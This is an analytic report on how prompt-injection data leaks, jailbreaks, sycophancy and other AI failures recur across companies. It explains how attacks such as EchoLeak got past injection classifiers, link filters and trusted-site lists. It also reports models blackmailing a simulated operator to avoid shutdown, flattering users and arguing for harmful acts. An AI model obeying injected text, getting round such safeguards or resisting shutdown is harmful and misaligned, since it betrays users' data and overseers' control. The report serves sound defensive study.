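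OpenAI's repair didn't even cover all of ChatGPT. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the web app used OpenAI's servers to check whether an address was safe, so every other ChatGPT app needed its own check. The iPhone app lacked one in December 2023, as did the Mac app when OpenAI released it in 2024. Anthropic had a similar gap and fixed the leak in Claude's iPhone app only in December 2024.

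These cases can't be used to calculate a recurrence rate, because researchers rarely list the products they tested and found safe. The report dates also show only when somebody looked for the flaw, which may be long after it first appeared.

### When a trusted site passes the data on

The most common fix, a list of trusted sites from which images may load, has repeatedly failed in the same way. In Bard, Writer, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce's Agentforce, the email app Superhuman and Microsoft's Copilot Enterprise Search, researchers found that a trusted site could deliver the data to an outsider. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which the researchers registered themselves. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted addresses.

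The Microsoft 365 Copilot case, known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, is one of the best documented. Copilot could read an employee's emails and files, and an attacker only had to send the employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the hidden instructions and leak other data from the employee's account. Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter on links and a list of trusted sites. The filter covered the usual way of writing links and images but missed a less common one.

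Aim Security, a start-up, reported the flaw in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that the repair was unusually slow, partly because it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem. Microsoft published the flaw on 11 June and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

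Aim hoped that publication would make other companies with similar flaws "wake up", but Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products. A year later, another such flaw appeared at Microsoft itself. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis found in Copilot Enterprise Search. The victim had to click a link, but the data again left through an image request and a trusted site. Copilot's image filter started working only after the browser had sent the request. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

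### AI coding tools

A coding assistant can usually edit files and run commands, so injected text can do more damage there than in a chat window. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 vulnerabilities that the researcher Ari Marzouk had found in AI coding tools over six months. Marzouk called them IDEsaster, after the integrated development environment (IDE), the program used to write code. According to the article, the affected products include Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

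Marzouk found that several "universal attack chains" worked on every AI IDE tested. This is better evidence of recurrence than the image leaks because it covers every product tested. The attacks combined injected instructions with legitimate features of the tools. Such a feature may be harmless when only the programmer can use it but dangerous once a model can too, because the model might obey a stranger's text. Companies could therefore create the same flaw by adding different models to the same kind of program.

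Twenty-four of the vulnerabilities have CVE identifiers, which record that a flaw exists but not whether the tool's maker has fixed it.

Some makers leave part of the risk to their users. Zenity Labs, a security firm, showed that a malicious support ticket could make Cursor leak a secret key (Willison, 2026). Cursor called this a known issue and recommended that users connect the tool only to trusted content. In November 2025, Google's new coding tool, Antigravity, was vulnerable to the image leak, more than two years after Microsoft had fixed it in Bing Chat. The person who reported it said Google had classed it as "intended behavior", though Google listed data theft through prompt injection among Antigravity's known issues and said it was working on fixes.

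### Flaws inherited from shared agent software

Companies that build agents often use the same software to connect a model to its tools, so they can inherit a flaw as well as recreate it. Much of this software follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in late 2024. In May 2025, researchers attacked GitHub's official MCP server, which lets a model work with a user's projects. A malicious message in a public project could make the model reveal information about private ones. The server alone met all three of Willison's conditions, so anyone who connected it to a model took on the risk. Willison didn't know what the best fix would be.

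In April 2026, the firm OX Security reported a more basic flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on systems with a vulnerable MCP implementation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, the flaw affects the official software kits for four programming languages. These kits have more than 150 million downloads, and up to 200,000 servers may be exposed. Zealynx, a security company, puts the figure for public servers alone at about 7,000. The flaw concerns how the kits start other programs rather than how a model reads text, but it shows how quickly one design decision can reach thousands of deployers.

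Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected". In a fuller reply quoted by Zealynx, it called the design a secure default and said that checking the input is "the developer's responsibility", meaning whoever builds on the kits. There is a reasonable case for this, since the kits have to start programs to be useful and Anthropic can't know which commands each deployer wants to allow. But it leaves every deployer to write its own fix, whereas browser makers only had to include the new version of the image library libwebp after it was repaired. Zealynx lists nine CVE identifiers for products with the same underlying problem.

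### How far attacks on agents transfer

Some models are much more likely than others to obey injected text, so product design is only part of the explanation. The largest tests of this are public competitions run by Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

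Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models without knowing which was which. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, such as shopping or handling medical records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break the scenarios' rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every type of rule-breaking the organisers tested. Attacks hidden in material the agent read had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

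The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one attempt at each, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios when given ten. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. One reusable attack worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in 33% on models from both Cohere and Meta.

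*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition that tested only hidden instructions. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far below the 27.1% in the earlier competition, but the two competitions are hard to compare because the later one used a stricter definition of success and counted attempts differently.

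To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none succeeded on Opus 4.5 and 1% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% succeeded on weaker models. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

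The figures probably overstate natural transfer, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another. Attackers also knew more than they usually would in practice, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause. The sample of 44 attacks is small, but the difference between attacks from strong and weak models is large, and the same pattern appeared in the earlier competition.

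If attacks on the most resistant model also work on most others, other developers would learn the most from those attacks. But Gray Swan gave each participating developer only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, which keeps working attacks on a company's products away from its competitors. It gave the full set to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, which could warn the other developers.

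Gray Swan has kept running the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a new three-week bug bounty. The bounty covers the software that companies put around their models in real products, so it could show how much protection that software adds.

### Repairing the product or the model

A company can restrict which sites images load from without access to the model's weights or training data. A rival can often copy the idea from a public blog post. The rule also gives the same result every time, whatever the model has read. Willison considers this essential because an attacker can keep trying until something works, so a defence that stops 99% of attacks still fails.

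Notion tried both approaches. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Notion upgraded its detection of injected instructions, including those hidden in attached files. Three months later, PromptArmor hid an instruction in a CV and got Notion AI to leak a hiring tracker with salary expectations and notes on candidates. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* reports that the app asked the user to approve the change but had already loaded the image that leaked the data. PromptArmor didn't try to defeat the detection, since an attacker could put the same text on a web page, which Notion apparently didn't scan. The bug bounty service HackerOne had closed PromptArmor's report as not applicable before Notion's team saw it. The team fixed the flaw the night it heard about it.

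But a product fix blocks only the attack route it was written for. In June 2025, researchers reported a leak in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The outside request came from OpenAI's servers, so blocking images in the user's browser would not have stopped the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

Anthropic had tried to prevent such leaks in Claude by letting it open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and Willison reported in July 2026 that a researcher had used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the ability to follow those links. It said its own staff had already found the gap, in which case the researcher rediscovered it independently.

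Improving a model gives some protection against attack routes nobody has thought of, and every product that uses the model benefits. Google seems to have made progress here. In Dziemian and colleagues' rerun, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model because some of the attacks, at most 369 of the 2,679, came from people who had targeted it. Without those attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would still be at least 36%, and Gemini 3 Pro's at most 19%.

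Rivals can't copy this kind of improvement from a blog post, and about one attack in 200 succeeded against even the best model in the competition. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call for product designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. These designs can make a product less useful. Amazon, for example, fixed a leak in its Q assistant by stopping it from showing any links.

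Blocking the ways data can leave an account also doesn't help when the harmful action is part of the agent's job. In one of the competition's scenarios, a marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. No data leaves the account, and an email assistant needs to be able to mark messages as read. The company has to rely on the model to ignore the email's instruction or ask the user to approve even routine changes.

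## Do failures that need no attacker repeat from company to company?

Unlike jailbreaks and prompt injection, some failures happen with ordinary prompts and need no attacker. A chatbot may flatter someone into a bad decision, mishandle a conversation with a suicidal user, or agree to a harmful request. Companies can't find these failures by collecting jailbreaks, so they often learn of them from complaints, news reports and lawsuits.

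### What incident records can show

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced a way to group similar events, because one system can cause too many for editors to research separately. A face recognition system at a checkpoint, for example, might keep misidentifying travellers. McGregor and colleagues also hoped to collect inputs that had led to harm, so that companies could test their systems on them and prevent a recurrence.

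The database uses "variant" in a narrower sense than software engineers do. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines it as a distinct incident that involves the same system, with substantially similar causes and harms. If the homework assistant gives two pupils the same dangerous advice, the second incident can be a variant of the first, but the same advice from a rival's assistant can only be linked as a related incident. The number of variants therefore doesn't measure repetition between companies. It is also an imperfect measure of repetition within one company, because editors may create a new incident when grouping would hide important differences, and a product can keep its name while the model inside it changes.

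A researcher could instead search the database for similar incidents at different companies. This would show that people had reported the same kind of harm at each one, and when, but not how common the harm was. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating incident counts as safety rates, because the records over-represent prominent companies and English-language news. Counts also don't account for the number of users. Suppose one chatbot has 20 recorded incidents and 400 million users, while another has five incidents and 50 million users. The second has twice as many recorded incidents per user.

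The database also generally excludes failures that occur only in testing. If a company copies a rival's fix before anyone is hurt, the database may not record it, so fixes that carry over are harder to see than fixes that don't.

### Flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

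OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that several changes had each looked helpful but had probably made its model sycophantic when combined. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It promised to add one, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when other results were good.

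The cause was already public. The Associated Press (2026) quotes a paper, presented by Anthropic's researchers at a 2024 conference, that describes sycophancy as a "general behavior of AI assistants" and attributes it partly to training on human preferences. OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", but the company had no test that could have stopped the launch.

Other companies' models are sycophantic too. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested chatbots from seven companies, including Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and published the results in *Science* in March 2026. On average, the chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, including when users described deception or illegal conduct, according to Fortune (2026).

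*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing 102 models from 17 companies with 60 standard messages. In each message, a user described a decision, such as how to invest some money, and said which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the average slant has shown no significant trend since 2024. If the industry had responded to OpenAI's withdrawal of an extremely flattering model by fixing ordinary sycophancy, the slant should have shrunk. Companies may still have become better at preventing extreme flattery, which this test could easily miss.

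It is less clear that a mild slant does much harm. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann found that those who consulted a sycophantic chatbot ended up closer to people with the opposite leaning than those who decided alone did. The chatbot's useful information apparently outweighed its bias. Some developers may therefore consider a little sycophancy acceptable and see no flaw to fix. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy.

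Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic and then recovered. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts that invited flattery or false agreement, and scored the answers from 1 (neutral or a refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement). Without added instructions, the average rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 models to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 models. Across all test conditions, the best Gemini 3 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. These scores call for some caution because the main judge was one of the tested Gemini models, and three of the five people who checked its work were Keough's relatives.

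Keough also tried a short instruction telling the models to put truth above agreement. On prompts that demanded praise, it cut the average score from 3.27 to 1.28. Any deployer could copy such an instruction, so a lack of technical means probably isn't why sycophancy persists. It also isn't clear that users want more sycophancy. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, although OpenAI had found that thumbs-up ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

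### Users in suicidal crisis

In December 2025, US state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies about harm that chatbots had reportedly contributed to. Their examples included the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida, who had used Character.AI, and a 16-year-old in California, who had used ChatGPT.

The boy in Florida died in February 2024. That October, his mother sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and the company announced a pop-up that would direct users to a crisis line if they mentioned suicide or self-harm. The boy in California died in April 2025, six months after the first case made national news.

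Adam Raine's case involved harm similar to that in the Character.AI case, but copying that company's crisis-line pop-up would not have been enough to protect him. ChatGPT already referred suicidal users to crisis lines and, according to the *New York Times*, had done so repeatedly in his conversations. His parents alleged in an August 2025 lawsuit that it had also encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

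Several companies then made changes within about three months. Meta said in August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November. The timing suggests that the companies were responding to the same public pressure. But they chose different remedies, and OpenAI and Character Technologies were each defending their own lawsuits. The changes are therefore weak evidence that any company learned a fix from another.

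### Sexualised images of real people

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. The news site 404 Media traced them to a group whose members used Microsoft's image generator, Designer, and Microsoft tightened its safeguards.

The problem later appeared at other companies. In August 2025, *The Verge* reported that a video generator from xAI, the maker of Grok, had made topless videos of Swift without being asked for nudity. That December, *WIRED* found that plain requests could get Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. Around the new year, users of X did the same with Grok on a much larger scale. xAI responded by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January 2026, X announced that it would also block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

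Microsoft's scandal had made the danger public almost two years earlier. But these companies may not all have had the same flaw. xAI's generator had a "spicy" mode for adult content, so some of its output resulted from the company's decision to allow more, whereas Google and OpenAI had rules against making sexual images of people without their consent. To prevent a repeat, xAI had to change what the product was supposed to do as well as improve its filters.

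### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some external safeguards switched off. They published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and compared them with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested except o3. In the most serious cases, a model at first encouraged a simulated user with apparent delusions to seek help, then started supporting the delusions after a few more messages. This happened most often in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so both companies' leading general-purpose models had the same failure. Models from both companies also sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down, though only in contrived scenarios that gave them a strong reason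 to.

The companies' models didn't fail in all the same ways. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than the Claude models to help with harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes.

The exercise let each company compare its models with a rival's on the same tests, which public records rarely allow. Its effect on later models is hard to isolate. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released earlier that August, was less sycophantic, but the company had been working on sycophancy since April.

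### One report to three companies

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) found that many models from several companies refused to help with a serious crime but would try to persuade somebody else to commit it, even without a jailbreak. The researchers told each model to argue for a statement in a conversation with a simulated user, and a separate model judged whether it had tried to persuade the user. The topics ranged from harmless opinions to 100 that everyone would consider harmful, such as human trafficking and mass murder. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of those 100, but refused every time the researchers asked directly for help with the same acts.

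The team sent an early version of the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, then retested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its attempt rate was about 50 percentage points lower than that of earlier versions on physical violence and on the sexual assault of minors. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 made almost no attempts on the harmful topics.

This looked like a fix reaching three companies in a few months, but it didn't last at Google. The table combines the original results with those in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026).

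| Company | Earlier model | Attempts on harmful topics | Later model | Attempts on harmful topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 59% | GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | About 30% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | Gemini 3 Pro | About 90% with low reasoning, 25% with high |

Kowal and colleagues checked whether the wording of their instructions explained Gemini 3 Pro's result. When they removed a line describing the task as research and another urging the model to try as hard as possible, it still attempted persuasion on 75% of the harmful topics. In its safety report, Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate users than earlier models, but saw no evidence that it was more effective at it.

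The disclosure may have caused some of the improvement. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) reports that Google quickly started work on the problem after hearing from the researchers. But the attempt rate had already varied widely between versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the drop in Google's rate could have been more of the same variation.

The case is even weaker for the other two companies. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had refused nearly all the harmful topics in the original tests. Both companies therefore already knew how to train a model to resist these requests, and might have extended that training to their other models anyway. Holding back some similar topics for a later test, as FAR.AI did with some of its jailbreaks, would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

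### Does scandal spread fixes better than private reports?

A scandal at one company can prompt warnings to others that a private report would never reach. In August 2025, after revelations that Meta had approved sexualised role-play between chatbots and children, 44 state attorneys general warned 13 companies, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). In the December letter, sent to the same 13 companies, the attorneys general used OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o mistake to explain how training on user ratings can cause sycophancy. They told all the companies to test for sycophancy before release, recall products they couldn't make safe and publicly log incidents. They also warned that failing to add safeguards might break state laws.

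Public pressure can also make a company act quickly. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, while many of the privately reported image leaks in chat products took months to fix.

However, warning 13 companies doesn't ensure that they all fix the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann still found sycophancy in every model they tested, including those current in September 2026. Microsoft's scandal over sexual images didn't prevent xAI's, and the publicity about Character.AI didn't lead OpenAI to find the weakness in ChatGPT's long conversations in time. The sharpest measured improvement in these cases followed FAR.AI's private report, though the report's role is uncertain.

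The persuasion case doesn't show that private reports work better, either. FAR.AI had published its findings and test by August 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Google therefore had a private report, a public report and a free test that would have revealed the problem, but it still released a model that did worse than its predecessor.

Scandals and private reports also tend to involve different kinds of failure. A scandal usually needs a victim or a shocking example, and a company might act quickly on such a case however it heard of it. Private reports more often concern flaws that haven't yet hurt anyone, but they can include the prompts and measurements that engineers need to reproduce them. For a fairer comparison, researchers could take several similar flaws, report some privately to every company and publicise the rest, then retest all the companies' models over at least two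 releases. Withholding a warning about a dangerous flaw would be hard to justify, so they would have to limit the experiment to minor ones.

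## Does a fix cover more than the case that was reported?

A flaw report usually contains one prompt or a few conversations, and the company has to decide how much more its fix should cover. If the fix is too narrow, attackers can switch to a variant, as they did after Apple's incomplete iPhone patch in 2021, but a fix that is too broad blocks people who were doing nothing wrong.

The table ranks five kinds of fix from narrowest to widest reach. The examples use the homework assistant that gives away answers when a pupil puts the question inside a story.

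| Fix | Example | Main cost | Could a rival copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known text | Reject the pupil's exact story | Almost none | Yes, if it has the text |
| Train on examples of a technique | Train the assistant to refuse thousands of questions wrapped in stories | Extra training and some wrong refusals | Yes, if it has an example to start from |
| Add a classifier for a type of content | Have a second model stop any reply that contains a full solution | Computing power and wrongly blocked requests | The method, but it must train its own classifier |
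| Remove knowledge from training | Leave worked solutions out of the training data | Lost ability, including for honest users | The method, when it next trains a model |
| Limit what the product can do | Show only hints until a teacher unlocks the answer | Lost features | Yes, if it accepts the loss |

A text filter compares each request with a list, so changing a few words can defeat it. Training on examples can cover new wordings of the same technique. A content classifier checks what the user is asking for or what the model is about to reply, so it may stop a technique that nobody has reported. Removing knowledge should work however the user asks, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. A limit on the product can hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

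A fix that covers many cases isn't necessarily strong. Filtering the training data affects every request but may only slightly reduce the harm a model can do, while a text filter may always block the one thing it targets.

### Learning from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defence can learn from one example of an attack. It compared five defences on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave each defence one successful example of each of six known jailbreak techniques. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers used these to train or adjust the defence. They then tested it against new attacks that used the same techniques and against variants it had never encountered.

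The best defence was a retrained safety classifier that screened prompts before they reached the model. It cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for the original techniques and 93.6% for the variants, and only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Filters that looked for patterns in the text also worked well against the original techniques, but their effectiveness dropped much more against the variants.

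Even after a 93.6% cut, an attacker who keeps trying can still have a good chance of success. Suppose an attack worked half the time before the fix. Afterward, the original technique would work on 0.2% of attempts and a variant on 3.2%. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% with the original technique and 80% with the variant. The researchers also used a fixed set of variants, whereas a real attacker could keep changing the prompt until something got past the new classifier. The method also only helps if the company notices the first successful attack.

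A rival could copy this approach quite easily without an especially advanced model, because the number of imitations mattered much more than the ability of the model that wrote them. But the rival would still need an example of the attack, which may have been reported only to another company.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

A company can also base a fix on the content it wants to block instead of the attacks it has seen. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic writes rules for what is harmful and what is acceptable, generates training examples from those rules, and trains classifiers on the examples. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and retrain the classifiers.

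The first version increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real requests. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 38,000 refusals a day. Most would probably affect people with harmless questions, since very few users want help with weapons.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past this design by splitting a harmful request into pieces or by disguising the answer. One classifier read the request and another read only the answer, so neither could always interpret a disguised answer. The researchers replaced them with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This covers a class of disguises, including ones nobody has tried yet.

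They then reduced the amount of computation the system needs. In the final version, a simple calculation called a linear probe checks the main model's internal activity during every exchange. This adds almost no computation, because the model produces that activity anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than two ordinary classifiers do.

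Anthropic tested each version by paying people to find jailbreaks for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Computing cost compared with the old design | Real requests refused |
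|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, request and answer checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Answer checked with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computing power is large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the testers found so few jailbreaks. If the final version had been as easy to break as the old design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Still, in more than 1,700 hours of testing, the testers found no jailbreak for the final version that answered all eight questions in that much detail.

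Most of the fall in refusals didn't come from the new design. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in the final version, but the old design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for this comparison.

OpenAI had already built a similar two-stage system. Its first classifier checks whether a request concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and a second one, which uses more computing power, examines the requests that do. Cunningham and colleagues cite this system, so Anthropic's researchers knew about the design. But a company can copy only the general idea of a probe, since a probe trained on Claude's internal activity wouldn't work on GPT.

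Automated search has since bypassed strong deployed classifiers. CNAS reports that in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found within hours a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and a more limited one for Claude Fable 5, although FAR.AI's fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak for either model.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

In June 2026, one jailbreak led to Claude Fable 5 being taken offline for nearly three weeks. The model had strong safeguards because it was built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials about the model.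 On 12 June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models.

In one case, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a vulnerability and write code showing that an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could produce the same demonstration, and all eight did. They were five older Claude models (including the small Claude Haiku 4.5), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work, not to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

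Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports a different account from David Sacks, a White House adviser, who said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Someone close to the company said it had been given 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had.

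Anthropic argued that other models could do the same, but the administration still maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026). An official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, while officials seem to have worried more about what such a capable model might do once someone bypassed its safeguards. The eight-model test is good evidence about what the jailbreak produced, but weaker evidence about what it could lead to, because a technique that produced a simple demonstration might also work on a harder task.

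Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She argued in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing software. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, against the export controls. He said Amazon's findings didn't seem unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

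Working with the government, Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, tried the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variants. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 that summer suggests that the safeguards together cover much more than that technique, but most of them were in place before Amazon's report. It is also unclear how much harm the new classifier prevents, because Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. That older model is one of the eight that could produce the same demonstration,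 so it may give users much the same help.

### What wrongly blocked requests cost

Moussouris was at least partly right to warn about the drawbacks of a fix, since the new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

Some of these interruptions are deliberate. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches the harmless requests inside the margin, but not the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic thinks this happened with Amazon's jailbreak. A wider margin therefore gives some protection against variants nobody has seen, but it also blocks more legitimate requests, whether or not anyone attacks. Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged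 that this harmed its relations with customers.

In biology, the safety margin was so wide that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms or lab results, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it, which cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

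So a company can start with a crude, broad fix and narrow it later. Any rival could copy the broad version immediately, though its own biology users would lose the same features. The narrower version is harder to copy because it depends on detailed rules, expert advice and new training data. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocks dangerous biology requests, but its announcement has no figures on jailbreaks. Fable 5 still doesn't help with professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

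### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, in October 2026. It couldn't rely on classifiers because people who download a model can run it without them. Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, while keeping general coding, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would advance the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability.

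To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot trained a similar version without them and ran both versions on its own test of exploiting software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results alongside those of two other open-weight models.

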